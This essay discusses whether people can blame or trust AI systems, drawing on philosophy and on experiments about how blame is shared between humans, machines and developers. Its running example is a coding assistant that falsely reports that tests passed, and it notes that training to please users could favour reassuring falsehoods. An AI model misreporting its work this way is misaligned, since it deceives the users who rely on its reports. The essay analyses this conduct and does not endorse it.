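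The proposal to have some machines learn to respond to blame is mainly meant to protect relations between people. People blame computers even though they know computers are not proper targets, and someone who blames usually expects a reply. If machines never reply, blamers will be frustrated and may gradually lose the habit of holding one another to account. Children, who are still learning how to respond to others, would be most at risk. People already soften their blame towards children and would probably make similar allowances for machines, so Tigard and his colleagues don't expect them to treat responsive robots exactly like other adults. Tigard and his colleagues therefore recommend a compromise, in which some machines learn to respond and people adjust what they expect of them.

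This argument assumes that habits formed with machines carry over to dealings with people. If so, bad habits could carry over too. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible*, point out that many voice assistants have female voices and do work that people associate with women. In one study they describe, men preferred apologetic assistants with female voices to those with male voices, and interrupted assistants more often than women did. In another, men reported liking male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did so. An assistant that meekly accepts blame in a woman's voice might teach users to expect the same from women. Stedtler and Leventi would rather have designers disrupt such expectations than make every interaction as smooth as possible.

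They also report that people prefer robots that blame themselves for a mistake over robots that blame the user or the team. This gives companies a reason to build products that apologise well, whether or not anyone fixes the fault. If the coding assistant apologises for its false report but makes another a week later, the apology may only have soothed a customer who would otherwise have complained to the developer.

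### Getting the benefits without the blame

Gogoshin questions whether it would matter much if people could no longer blame anyone for what machines do. Gogoshin traces the many purposes of blame to two main ones, encouraging responsible conduct and getting harm repaired. Gogoshin argues that AI threatens neither, because people can pursue both in other ways and blame is often a poor way to achieve them. For example, blame can make it harder for people with addictions to change. It can also teach people to avoid censure instead of harm, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit only for fear of a fine.

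Gogoshin's main example, taken from the philosopher Bruce Waller, is the car maker Toyota. Toyota once fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid their mistakes and small faults grew into large ones. Later the company began to treat each reported fault as useful information about the manufacturing process, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller says errors in air traffic control fell dramatically after a similar change.

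These are before-and-after stories, and Toyota changed other things at the same time, such as how much it listened to its workers. The stories also concern people, who hide mistakes because they fear punishment. They are therefore better evidence about how a company should treat its engineers after an AI failure than about how users should treat the AI.

Gogoshin wants the people with a legitimate stake in an AI system to take control before anyone deploys it. They would have to know what the system does and how often it fails, and agree that it is needed and serves the public interest. If it then did harm, developers could reform it more easily than anyone can reform a person. Gogoshin doesn't specify exactly who these stakeholders are, and concedes that current decisions about AI do not consistently involve them. People who had no say over a system's release may have few ways to object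 except to complain afterwards. Gogoshin may be right that a well-run society could do without blame, but Altehenger and Menges claim only that there is some reason to blame machines in the world as it is.

### Public blame as diagnostic data

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that AI systems can't be responsible because these systems lack moral understanding and can't make amends. But Killoran and Park think institutions should study the blame people direct at AI systems. They call this blame telemetry, a word for the readings that equipment sends back about its own condition.

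Their example is a 2023 lawsuit by families of dead patients against the American health insurer UnitedHealth. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

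Killoran and Park sort public blame into three categories:

- **Ignorance.** People say that they don't know how the system works, or that something inside it must be wrong. This suggests that its makers or operators have explained it badly.
- **Diminished control.** People say that the system ignored them or that they couldn't change its decision. This suggests that the design has taken too much authority away from humans.
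- **Condemnation.** People say that the system is unethical or put lives at risk. This suggests that the outcome broke a shared norm, so a technical repair may not be enough.

Each category is meant to lead investigators to parties the law can already hold liable, such as developers through product liability and hospitals or insurers through negligence. If a patient's daughter complains that the algorithm overruled her father's doctor, her complaint falls under diminished control. Even if UnitedHealth is right that a human reviewer made the decision, her complaint gives investigators a good reason to ask how free the reviewers were to depart from the algorithm.

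This is a sensible way to use complaints, but Killoran and Park don't test whether each kind of complaint comes from the matching kind of failure. There is some reason to doubt this in the case of ignorance. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 participants and found that blame did not depend on whether the AI system was explainable. If people blamed machines largely because they couldn't see how the machines worked, they should have blamed explainable ones less. Someone also has to read the complaints, and the company that receives them may be at fault.

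### Does blaming the machine protect the people behind it?

In 2017, the German airline Lufthansa became noticeably more expensive after its biggest domestic competitor went bankrupt. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms" (quoted in Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021, *Hiding Behind Machines*). The main objection to blaming machines is that companies can hide behind them, because the more blame a machine attracts, the less may be left for the people who built it, sold it or chose to use it.

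Altehenger and Menges accept that this is a real danger. They reply that the reason to blame a machine is only *pro tanto*, so the danger can outweigh it, and that in some cases there is no human culprit to shield. Killoran and Park also accept the warning, but they think that dismissing all blame of machines as scapegoating throws away useful information. The strength of these replies depends on how often blaming a machine shields its makers. If it reliably did, the reason to blame the machine would nearly always be outweighed.

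In experiments, people often blame a human user less when a machine helped cause the harm. There is less evidence about developers, and it does not show that they escape blame.

#### Drivers, delegators and soldiers

Feier and colleagues tested the objection with real money. In 2019, 149 participants at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whose answers would determine another participant's payment. Some chose between their own answers and those of another person in the room, and others between their own and those of an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. The participants whose payment was at stake could then add up to €4 to the chooser's earnings or deduct up to €4.

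When the outcome was good, delegating did not reduce the chooser's reward. Participants added an average of €2.70 when the chooser had succeeded by delegating to the machine and €2.38 when the chooser had succeeded without help, a difference that could be due to chance. When the outcome was bad, choosers who had delegated to a machine fared significantly better than those who had delegated to a person, even though they had not been more careful, since the machine was no more reliable than a person. Choosers don't seem to have foreseen this advantage, since they were about as willing to delegate to a person as to a machine. A manager who did foresee it would have a reason to give unpleasant decisions to software.

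*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared how responsible people hold a human and a machine. Its 746 participants read about a driver with an AI assistant, which gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and rated the responsibility of each on a 200-point scale. In the stories that ended in a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower when the assistant was active than when it was inactive, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. These are roughly a medium and a large effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.54 and 0.95). The increase for the assistant was larger than the decrease for the driver, so people were not dividing a fixed amount of responsibility. They still held the driver more responsible than the assistant, by 68 points.

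When there was no crash, the active assistant's rating was 137 points higher than the inactive one's, so it received far more credit than blame. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Participants agreed throughout that the assistant was a tool, but still held it responsible.

In a follow-up with 194 participants, Longin and colleagues described the same device without mentioning AI, and participants no longer assigned it a share of the responsibility for a crash. They conclude that people share out responsibility because AI is involved. That seems right for the device, but the result for the driver is less clear. The driver's rating was still 17 points lower when the ordinary device was active. This difference was not significant in their statistical model, but the follow-up had only half as many participants as the original crash stories. People may hold drivers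 less responsible partly because they have a warning device at all, whether or not it uses AI.

*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) examines humans and machines that act independently and both contribute to a harm, with examples from driving, medicine and war. Across three studies with 628 participants, people blamed agents that had violated a norm more than agents that had not, and this effect was no different for machines. In the last study, blaming one agent reduced blame for the other, whichever of them was human. This suggests that blaming a machine reduces the blame a person receives, but no more than blaming another person would.

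This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Feier and colleagues that delegators fared better after a machine's failure than after a human's. The results may differ because Feier's delegators had chosen who would do the task, while Meier's humans were acting alongside the machine. People may hold a delegator responsible for choosing an unreliable person but not an unreliable program. The measures also differed, since one team collected questionnaire ratings and the other had participants decide whether to take someone's money.

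Delegation also affected blame in the experiments reported in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2025). For identical harms, participants blamed people who drove a car themselves more than people who used a self-driving one, and blamed soldiers who acted in person more than soldiers who left the task to a robot. Participants shifted more blame to others when the humans were less involved or knew less about the programming behind the harm. A passenger who wasn't steering and didn't know what the car would do plausibly deserves less blame than a driver, who had more control and knowledge, so this shift need not be scapegoating.

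#### Who gets more blame, the human or the machine?

Experiments disagree on whether people blame human or automated drivers more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a 2019 study of almost 5,000 people, who blamed the human more when a human and a semi-automated car shared the driving and both made mistakes. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites work by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more across the situations tested. The difference may partly depend on whether a human was also at the wheel.

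Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, found that people blamed humans and machines about equally, and neither very much. The cases came from records of Florida defendants whom a computer program had scored for their risk of reoffending. In one study, 200 participants rated a human or an AI program that advised a judge on whether to grant bail. In the other, 194 participants rated a human or a program that made the decision itself. Participants thought the task, and the authority to carry it out, belonged more to the humans, by at least 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. They most wanted a justification of the advice or decision, from humans and programs alike. This suggests that people expect a conversation when a machine makes a serious decision, whether or not the machine can take part in one. But participants in the first study rated only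 the adviser, not the judge who followed the advice, so the results can't show whether blaming the program helped the judge.

#### Developers

Drivers, delegators and judges use machines, but the objection is mainly about the people who make them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tested the effect of adding a developer to a story about a harm that involved an AI system and its user. The developer had either failed to evaluate the system or ignored the results for profit, and participants judged these two failings similarly. Adding the developer hardly changed their ratings of the AI but lowered their ratings of the user, most clearly when the AI had a moderate degree of agency. Participants still held the developer causally responsible when they saw the AI as a main cause. These results are some evidence against the objection, although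 they don't show how much responsibility the developer would have carried in a story without an AI.

People can also blame an AI and the humans involved at the same time. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), a qualitative study, participants faulted the human user in every scenario, even when they agreed that the AI had behaved badly. One thought it strange that the user kept arguing with a machine when "you can always just walk away". Others blamed the programmer or developer, whom they saw as the source of anything the technology does.

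Blame also does not settle who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* describes an earlier survey in which people held developers and users responsible for harm that machines had caused, and expected developers to pay more. In another experiment it describes, however, participants read stories based on publicised AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, they judged the AI's conduct to be more wrong but did not think any worse of the organisation, the programmers or the users behind it.

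#### When a machine's luck affects its blame

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found a pattern that looks like the reverse of scapegoating. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either the season was dry and many people fell seriously ill, or it was so rainy that nobody did.

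What Jarvis knew affected blame most. It accounted for about 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, while the kind of agent accounted for about 4%. Participants were as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the employee did. Stuart and Kneer also let them say, more cautiously, that the robot "had information" about it, but participants showed no special preference for this wording.

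Yet when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company. They even blamed a robot that knowingly polluted the water less if people fell ill than if the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. This is a guess, because they did not ask participants to rate any human in the robot's story. The effect may also be fragile. Each of the twelve versions of the story had about 43 readers, and the difference in blame between the two outcomes only just reached statistical significance when the robot knew about the pollution and fell short when it didn't.

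If the effect is real, it undermines the hope that blame could teach machines to behave better. A robot that learned from these participants would receive milder criticism when it made people ill than when, by luck, no one fell ill, and Stuart and Kneer warn that it might learn to choose the more harmful action. An investigator who reads complaints as Killoran and Park recommend could correct for this bias, but a training process that took every complaint at face value would pass it on to the machine.

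## Is withdrawing trust from an AI system more than ceasing to rely on it?

The programmer who received the false test report may stop believing the assistant when it reports that the tests have passed, and run them herself, without blaming anything for the false report. People also stop believing colleagues who have misled them, and losing their trust may hurt a colleague and make him more careful. Whether the assistant can be affected in a comparable way depends on what trust adds to reliance, and on what people are doing when they withdraw trust.

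### What trust adds to reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), starts from the fact that people can't look after everything they care about, so they leave some things in others' care. But trusting someone involves more than depending on them. In Baier's best-known example, the people of Königsberg relied on Immanuel Kant to take his walk at the same time every day, much as they might have relied on a clock. If he had stayed at home one afternoon, someone might have been late for an appointment, but Kant would not have let anyone down.

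Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Many later philosophers dropped "let down" and made vulnerability to betrayal the mark of trust, as *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out. This makes trust in machines sound more absurd than Baier's own words do, because saying that a navigation app betrayed you is much odder than saying it let you down.

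Katherine Hawley used commitments to distinguish trust from reliance. *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion, 2024) borrows her example of a colleague, John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may come to rely on them for lunch and be disappointed on the day he brings none, but you can't hold it against him, because he never undertook to feed you. For Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but choosing not to rely on them to meet it, as *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) explains. Since John has no such commitment, you neither trust nor distrust him about lunch.

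Karen Jones emphasised that trustworthy people respond to being counted on. A trustworthy friend keeps your secret partly because you are counting on her to, whereas the weather is not affected by anyone counting on it.

Hawley's account raises the question of whether the coding assistant commits itself to anything when it produces the sentence "I will run the tests", or whether the sentence only looks like a promise. Jones's account raises the question of whether the programmer's dependence on the assistant affects what it does.

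### The argument that AI does not respond to trust

Pepijn Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, builds on Jones's account and concludes that people should not trust AI systems. He argues that depending on others makes people vulnerable, and that trusting someone reduces this vulnerability because it lets them know "I'm counting on you". A trustworthy person treats that message as an extra reason to do what they are being counted on to do, though not always a decisive one. The message has more force in a society that encourages trustworthiness and blames people who lack it. Current AI systems don't respond to it. A car is no less likely to break down because its driver expects it to last the trip, and YouTube's recommendations don't improve because viewers trust them. Trust can't reduce vulnerability without a response, so people only rely on these systems.

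Pepijn Al takes the same view of blame. A friend who passes on your secret has betrayed you, and blaming him may change what he does next time. Google Maps cannot betray your trust by giving you a wrong turn, and blaming it for doing so will not change its routes. Al therefore wants people to direct both trust and blame at developers and at the institutions and people who put AI systems to use, because they can respond and should answer for the failures.

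He thinks trust can extend beyond human beings. A hospital can be trustworthy, but good treatment is not enough; the people in it must care that patients are counting on them. A dog can respond to its owner's trust, unlike a parrot that talks on command. By the same test, a machine that responded to trust in the right way would qualify for it.

Similar reasoning has led some philosophers to reject the phrase "trustworthy AI", which a European Union expert group used in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Most people will never read the guidelines, and the label may encourage them to think the software itself can keep or betray their trust. When it fails, they may feel betrayed by the software and overlook the company behind it. They may feel betrayed even when the failure was a pure accident. Companies also have a reason to make their products seem more human, since people often trust such products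 more. These critics would rather call the systems reliable or safe, and ask whether the people who build and use them deserve trust.

They admit that part of this is speculation, because nobody had tested how the labels affect people's attitudes. The experiments on blame offer only limited support for the worry about companies, since participants who blamed an AI system often blamed its developer too.

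### Trust without a response

Viehoff points out that people already talk of trusting a map app or a phone battery, and asks which concept of trust would be best for them to have. One candidate is the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's view that people trust something when they rely on it without questioning whether it will do what they expect. In this sense, people can trust a rope or the ground beneath their feet, and the people of Königsberg trusted Kant once they stopped wondering whether he would appear.

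On Nguyen's account, the programmer trusted the assistant if she had stopped asking herself whether its reports were true. *Caveat usor* (2023) uses a similar idea of trust and describes vigilance towards AI as a readiness to suspend this unquestioning attitude, perhaps only for a while, when signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. The programmer does this when she starts running the tests herself, and so she withdraws trust in Nguyen's sense. But she makes no demand on the assistant and needs nothing back from it.

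Viehoff compares accounts like Nguyen's with accounts that reserve trust for agents with human-like capacities. He asks how well each separates trust from reliance and explains cooperation, distrust, and people's feelings when trust fails. He finds neither kind of account clearly better, as long as everyone knows which concept of trust they are using. Critics such as Pepijn Al fear that in practice people will mix the two, calling a system trustworthy in a thin sense like Nguyen's and then assuming that it shares responsibility for its failures.

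Viehoff replies that restricting the word "trust" also has a drawback. If nobody can trust a machine, nobody can distrust one either, and a person with doubts about it can only decline to rely on it. That is a weak form of resistance when large companies supply technology that is hard to understand and that people have little choice but to use. Viehoff thinks people are then better off if they can feel distance, anger and resentment towards the technology, whether or not those feelings are appropriate to it. Open distrust may also show designers that the public expects more than a product that usually works, and so lead them to change it.

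This is an argument from usefulness, like Altehenger and Menges's argument for blaming machines, and it invites the same reply, that people could aim their distrust at the company. Distrust of the product is more specific, since the programmer may trust the developer to keep her code confidential and still distrust what its assistant reports about tests. But she could make the same point by complaining that the company sells an assistant whose reports she can't rely on, and Pepijn Al could accept that complaint as it stands. Viehoff, too, thinks that people are the ones who respond to the distrust. He adds that anyone who hopes to influence technology this way needs to understand how the feedback will affect its design.

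Kelp and Simion make the bolder claim that AI systems can already be trustworthy. On their account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. They argue that machines can have obligations because things with functions are subject to norms. A heart should pump blood by beating at a certain rate, and a car's navigation device should work out accurate routes once someone has installed it and switched it on. An AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to perform its function in the way its design or selection requires.

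Kelp and Simion use Hawley's sandwich example to answer the objection that machines can't betray us. In it, relying on John means predicting that he will bring lunch, while trusting him would mean being entitled to expect it of him. If that is the difference between reliance and trust, the norms that come with a machine's function entitle people to expect things of it. Kelp and Simion also think the answer matters because some AI systems diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors do, and people who don't trust these systems may be unwilling to rely on them.

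J. Adam Carter objected that the function of YouTube's recommender is to keep people watching, so it could be perfectly trustworthy on this account while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy only when it comes to keeping people watching. This seems right, but the verdict then depends on the system's function, which can be unclear. The coding assistant's designers presumably meant it to report test results accurately. But if its training favoured whatever pleased users, one could argue that its function is to please them, and that a reassuring falsehood would fulfil that function.

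Kelp and Simion's account also doesn't refute Pepijn Al's main point. A well-maintained car is disposed to start in the morning whether or not its owner trusts it. So they identify a reasonable sense in which a machine can be worthy of trust, but they don't show that trusting it, or ceasing to trust it, has any effect on it. Donati, in *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Moral Dimension in human-AI Interactions* (2025), looks for a middle position, in which dealing with artificial agents doesn't involve "genuine" trust but is morally more complex than relying on an inanimate object. If any machines fit that description, systems that learn from their users are good candidates.

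### Systems that learn from their users

In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Pepijn Al (2023) limits his claim to "narrow AI systems". Language models complicate that claim in two ways.

Typing "I'm counting on you" to an AI assistant can change what it does next, unlike anything a driver says to a car. But the assistant is responding to the words rather than to the trust. The sentence would have the same effect if the user distrusted the assistant completely, and trust that the user never expressed would have no effect. Friends also need some sign that you trust them, but a friend who learns that the sign was insincere will usually take it differently from then on.

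Developers can also retrain a model on its users' responses. If many users reject false test reports, a later version may produce fewer of them. Even the YouTube example is open to question, because a system built to keep people watching may well change when they stop. But it would learn from whether they watch, and people can watch videos they don't believe.

Retraining still differs from what Jones's friend does. She keeps quiet partly because she already knows you are counting on her. Retraining happens after the failure, and it can make accurate reports more likely without the model treating anyone's dependence as a reason.

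This contrast creates a difficulty for Pepijn Al, because he accepts that dogs can be trustworthy. A dog also learns partly through rewards, and it probably doesn't understand being trusted as a reason for anything. He therefore has to explain why a model wouldn't be trustworthy after being trained to take more care when someone depends on it. He could reply that a dog responds to its own owner on the spot, whereas an assistant with fixed weights reflects what many earlier users did. That is a fair description of a typical product, but developers could build it differently.

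We could also treat the developer and the model together as one institution. Fei Song, whose view Kelp and Simion discuss, proposes that we trust whole networks, in which the members capable of good will are trustworthy and the other parts are reliable. A company that reads its customers' complaints and retrains its model accordingly would be responsive roughly as a hospital is. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every member means well and every part works. This is a good reason not to call every such network trustworthy, but it doesn't show that networks can't respond to trust.

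Pepijn Al's premise is close to true of an assistant whose weights stay fixed, but much less clearly true of the assistant together with the company that retrains it. His practical advice holds in both cases, because the developer decides whether users' responses ever reach the model.

### Is lowering your trust a way of blaming?

Withdrawing trust might be a way of holding something responsible even if nothing changes as a result. Scanlon views blame as a revised relationship, and Cameron Boult's *The Significance of Epistemic Blame* (2023) extends that view to epistemic failures, which are failures of belief and reasoning.

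People constantly depend on one another for information, such as where the nearest petrol station is or whether a meeting has moved. According to Boult, they stand in a relationship of mutual epistemic trust, in which each is confident that the others are reliable sources and is willing to rely on them, unless there is good reason not to. This trust is much thinner than the kind Jones describes, since it includes no expectation that the others will respond to being counted on. Someone who clings to a belief despite excellent evidence against it falls short of what the relationship requires. If you stop taking his word on the subject because you judge that he has done this, you are blaming him, even if you do it calmly. Merely finding out that someone knows less about a subject than you had assumed is not blame.

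Tim Smartt objected that people also lower their trust in those who are not at fault. A four-year-old and a victim of brainwashing both form beliefs badly, and it makes sense to be wary of what they say, but it would be unfair to blame them. Boult (2024) replies in *Epistemic Blame as Relationship Modification* that lowering your trust amounts to blame only when it reflects a judgement that the person is blameworthy. Otherwise it is just "prudence". Two people may therefore stop believing the same source and behave in the same way, while only one of them blames it.

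Piovarchy, in *Epistemic Blame isn’t Relationship Modification*, argues against this reply. Boult now holds that we expect others to avoid epistemic failures unless they have an excuse. Someone with an excuse for a bad belief therefore has not violated our expectations, but neither has someone whose belief is perfectly justified, so the account cannot distinguish an excused belief from a good one. It also needs a separate theory of who has an excuse, and Piovarchy suspects that such a theory would explain everything on its own, making the appeal to relationships unnecessary.

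Scanlon can handle excuses more easily because he thinks moral blame responds to people's attitudes towards one another. If a friend who promised to help you move house falls into a coma, you learn nothing from his absence about how much he cares. Reliability is different because people can care a great deal about getting things right and still reason badly.

On Boult's account, the programmer who stops believing the assistant blames it only if she also judges it blameworthy. He describes epistemic relationships as consisting of intentions and expectations on both sides, so the assistant would need its own intentions and expectations about her, not just a tendency to produce true sentences. If it has none, she is only being prudent. An observer can't tell from her conduct whether she is blaming the assistant or just being prudent, so people's withdrawal of trust from AI systems is no evidence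 that they hold those systems responsible.

Smartt's kind of case can also arise with a machine. If a broken tool misleads an assistant, the assistant has something like an excuse, but the programmer has just as much reason to check the assistant's reports until someone repairs the tool.

### Losing trust as losing a driving licence

In *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, Roman Heil (2025) thinks all sides of the debate have misclassified what people do when they lower their trust. He borrows the legal distinction between punishments and non-punitive measures. Punishments respond to culpable wrongdoing and express a negative judgement of the offender. Non-punitive measures also respond to unlawful conduct and have unpleasant consequences, but they don't presuppose fault and are mainly meant to prevent further harm.

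Under the German criminal code, for example, a driver may lose his licence because a medical condition makes him unsafe, or because he took part in an illegal street race, which showed that he lacks the character for driving. The racer may also be punished, but that is a separate response. For any such measure, the conduct must be a symptom of a condition that makes further violations sufficiently likely and serious, and the measure should end when that condition does.

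Heil argues that lowering epistemic trust fits the same description. In his main example, Amari learns that her colleague Stephen consults a fortune-teller before buying shares, and she decides to ignore his financial advice. In another example, which Heil takes from Daniel Greco, a mother loses a lot of money to an email scam because she is becoming senile, and her child decides to check any investment tips she passes on. The two responses are equally sensible, even though only Stephen is at fault. Both keep an unreliable source from spreading bad information.

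Some people reply that we only rely on the mother less and don't trust her less. Heil points out that trust is usually understood as reliance plus something further, so anyone who becomes less willing to rely on her must also be less willing to trust her.

Heil holds that a single slip normally isn't enough to justify lowering your trust in someone, because it gives little reason to expect more slips. Lowering trust may come with efforts to help, as when Amari asks Stephen why he believes a fortune-teller or explains how markets work. Another possible example from Heil is a coder whose colleagues review his code much more often after he has made too many errors. The programmer treats her assistant nearly the same way.

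Boult and Heil agree that people may lower their trust without blaming anyone. When people do blame, Boult takes the loss of trust to be part of the blame, while Heil takes it to be a separate response that happens to accompany it. Heil's account is easier to apply to machines, because the programmer needs to know only that the assistant has given false reports and is likely to give more. She can decide to check its work without settling whether it has intentions or whether its failure was culpable. She can also blame the company, just as a court can both punish a racer and take away his licence.

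The comparison with people is imperfect because the assistant has no known interest in being regarded as trustworthy. Heil weighs a person's interest in being regarded that way against the community's interest in good information, and this is part of why people shouldn't write someone off after one mistake. If the assistant has no such interest, the programmer may check its reports after a single error, or before it has made any, without treating it unfairly, and she need only consider the disadvantages for herself and other people.

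### When a user should start checking

A simple calculation shows how a user could withdraw reliance for purely preventive reasons. Suppose the programmer starts with no idea how often the assistant's test reports are correct, and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After *s* correct reports and *f* false ones, the probability that the next report is correct is then

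(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

After 48 correct reports and no false ones, this gives 49/50, or 0.98.

She must also consider the stakes. Suppose that when she doesn't check a report, it is worth 1 to her if correct, because it saves her time, and −20 if false, because a fault reaches the customers. A report she checks is worth 0, because checking takes as much time as the report would have saved. If the assistant is correct with probability *p*, accepting a report unchecked is worth *p* − 20(1 − *p*) on average, or 21*p* − 20. This is positive only if *p* is greater than 20/21, or about 0.952.

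| Reports so far | Estimated reliability | Average value of not checking | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 correct, 0 false | 49/50 = 0.980 | 0.58 | Rely |
| 48 correct, 1 false | 49/51 = 0.961 | 0.18 | Rely |
| 48 correct, 2 false | 49/52 = 0.942 | −0.21 | Check |
| 60 correct, 2 false | 61/64 = 0.953 | 0.02 | Rely |

The first false report lowers her estimate but doesn't change what she should do, much as Heil would expect of an isolated failure. The second takes the estimate below the threshold, and she starts checking. If the next twelve reports are all correct, she can stop checking. Another user, who loses only 5 from a false report, would have a threshold of 5/6 (about 0.833) and would have kept relying on the assistant throughout, even if the two users agreed completely about how reliable it is.

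The calculation assumes that all the reports are equally likely to be correct. If both false ones came when the tests were slow to run, she should check only the reports on slow tests. The calculation also assumes that she finds out which reports were false, but when she isn't checking, she may learn only of those that cause visible problems. Her old record also becomes a less reliable guide when the developer releases a new version of the model.

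She could start from a better estimate if the developer published how often the assistant's reports are correct. In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue that people who make decisions with AI need this kind of information, not morally trustworthy machines. They define moral trust as expecting someone to do the right thing for the right reasons, and they hold that AI systems can't recognise such reasons. Their main example is a tool that helps child welfare workers in the United States decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. Users found it unreliable when its risk score changed between runs without any obvious change in the information they had entered. Dorsch and Deroy cite evidence that people judge better how far to rely on a system when they see scores for its reliability. But a published average might not hold for the programmer's kind of work, so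 she would still have to take the two false reports into account.

The programmer could make this calculation without blaming the assistant or deciding whether it could respond to her. Her checking protects her and her customers, but it doesn't make the assistant any less likely to give a false report. Drivers who lose their licences usually want them back, and Heil notes that this can indirectly help to reform them. As far as anyone knows, the assistant has no wish to regain the programmer's trust.

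## What would an AI system need in order to learn from losing trust?

A driver who wants his licence back has a reason to drive more carefully. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that speakers need something comparable to lose. They hold that an entity can make assertions only if those it deals with can sanction it. If they are right, the coding assistant may not have asserted anything when it wrote "all tests passed", even though the programmer lost trust in it.

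### Speakers with nothing to lose

To assert something is to state it as a fact. People can also say a sentence without asserting it, for example to test a microphone. According to Butlin and Viebahn, something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and others can sanction it. A language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, because the function of its sentences is at most to be statistically likely. Further training for accuracy may give them a descriptive function. Butlin and Viebahn base the sanction requirement on the fact that assertion is a social practice with norms. They think even models with this further training fail it.

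Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain what the sanction requirement involves. It has three parts:

- Listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do so.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, as the programmer did when she counted false reports. Butlin and Viebahn accept that some chatbots may be sensitive to changes in their credibility, because developers train them on people's assessments of their answers. But they see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a current chatbot. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its accuracy and it responds to them, but it would be odd to say that they had sanctioned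 it. Butlin and Viebahn think a chatbot would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, for losing credibility to be bad for it.

Anyone who accepts Altehenger and colleagues' view of desire could dispute this. If a machine can want to repair programs, it has something to lose when people stop giving it programs to repair. But wanting to be believed doesn't make a speaker honest. A con artist wants very much to be believed, and getting caught may teach him to choose his victims better.

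Williams and Bayne are more permissive. Suppose a toddler answers the question "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" She may not fully understand the word or know what her listener knows, and losing credibility is not bad for her in any robust sense. Yet she seems to be on her way to asserting something, and she can learn from an adult who tells her that the animal in a picture is a rhinoceros, not a dinosaur. Williams and Bayne call this halfway stage proto-assertion. They think chatbots have reached it too, though with a different mix of abilities. Chatbots often defend, explain or retract what they have said, and some of their internal states work a little like beliefs. For instance, researchers found patterns of activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true, and they made the models treat false statements as true by shifting those patterns.

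Williams and Bayne deny that this view makes the thermometer a proto-asserter as well, because a thermometer can't defend its readings or switch between stating, asking and pretending. Other philosophers reject any halfway stage because they think one either asserts something or doesn't, just as one either places a bet or doesn't. That dispute matters less here than the fact that the toddler learns from correction before she has a reputation to protect. If she can learn this way, a stake in one's own credibility isn't necessary for learning, even if it is necessary for sanctions in the full sense.

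Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, is stricter than either. On this account, assertion depends on a form of respect, in which a speaker gives proper weight to what the listener is trying to find out and acts accordingly. When someone treats us with this respect in a shared project, we owe them the same in return. Almotahari argues that we don't owe it to language models, so they can't be showing it to us and therefore can't make assertions. Because Almotahari infers what machines can do from what people owe them, readers who are unsure whether people owe AI systems anything will be just as unsure about the conclusion.

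Even if the assistant can't assert anything, somebody might make assertions through it. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to the request an eight-year-old girl makes when her father sends her to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. Williams and Bayne doubt that this account works for general-purpose chatbots, because nobody composed or approved the particular sentence. It works better when an organisation endorses in advance whatever its system produces, as a police department might with software that issues traffic fines. A developer that guaranteed its assistant's test reports would come close to such an endorsement, and the developer does have a reputation to lose.

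### Chatbot apologies

People who have lost someone's trust often begin to win it back by apologising, and chatbots apologise readily. In October 2024 a user told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers was wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, asked what the topic had been and added, "Your trust is important to me".

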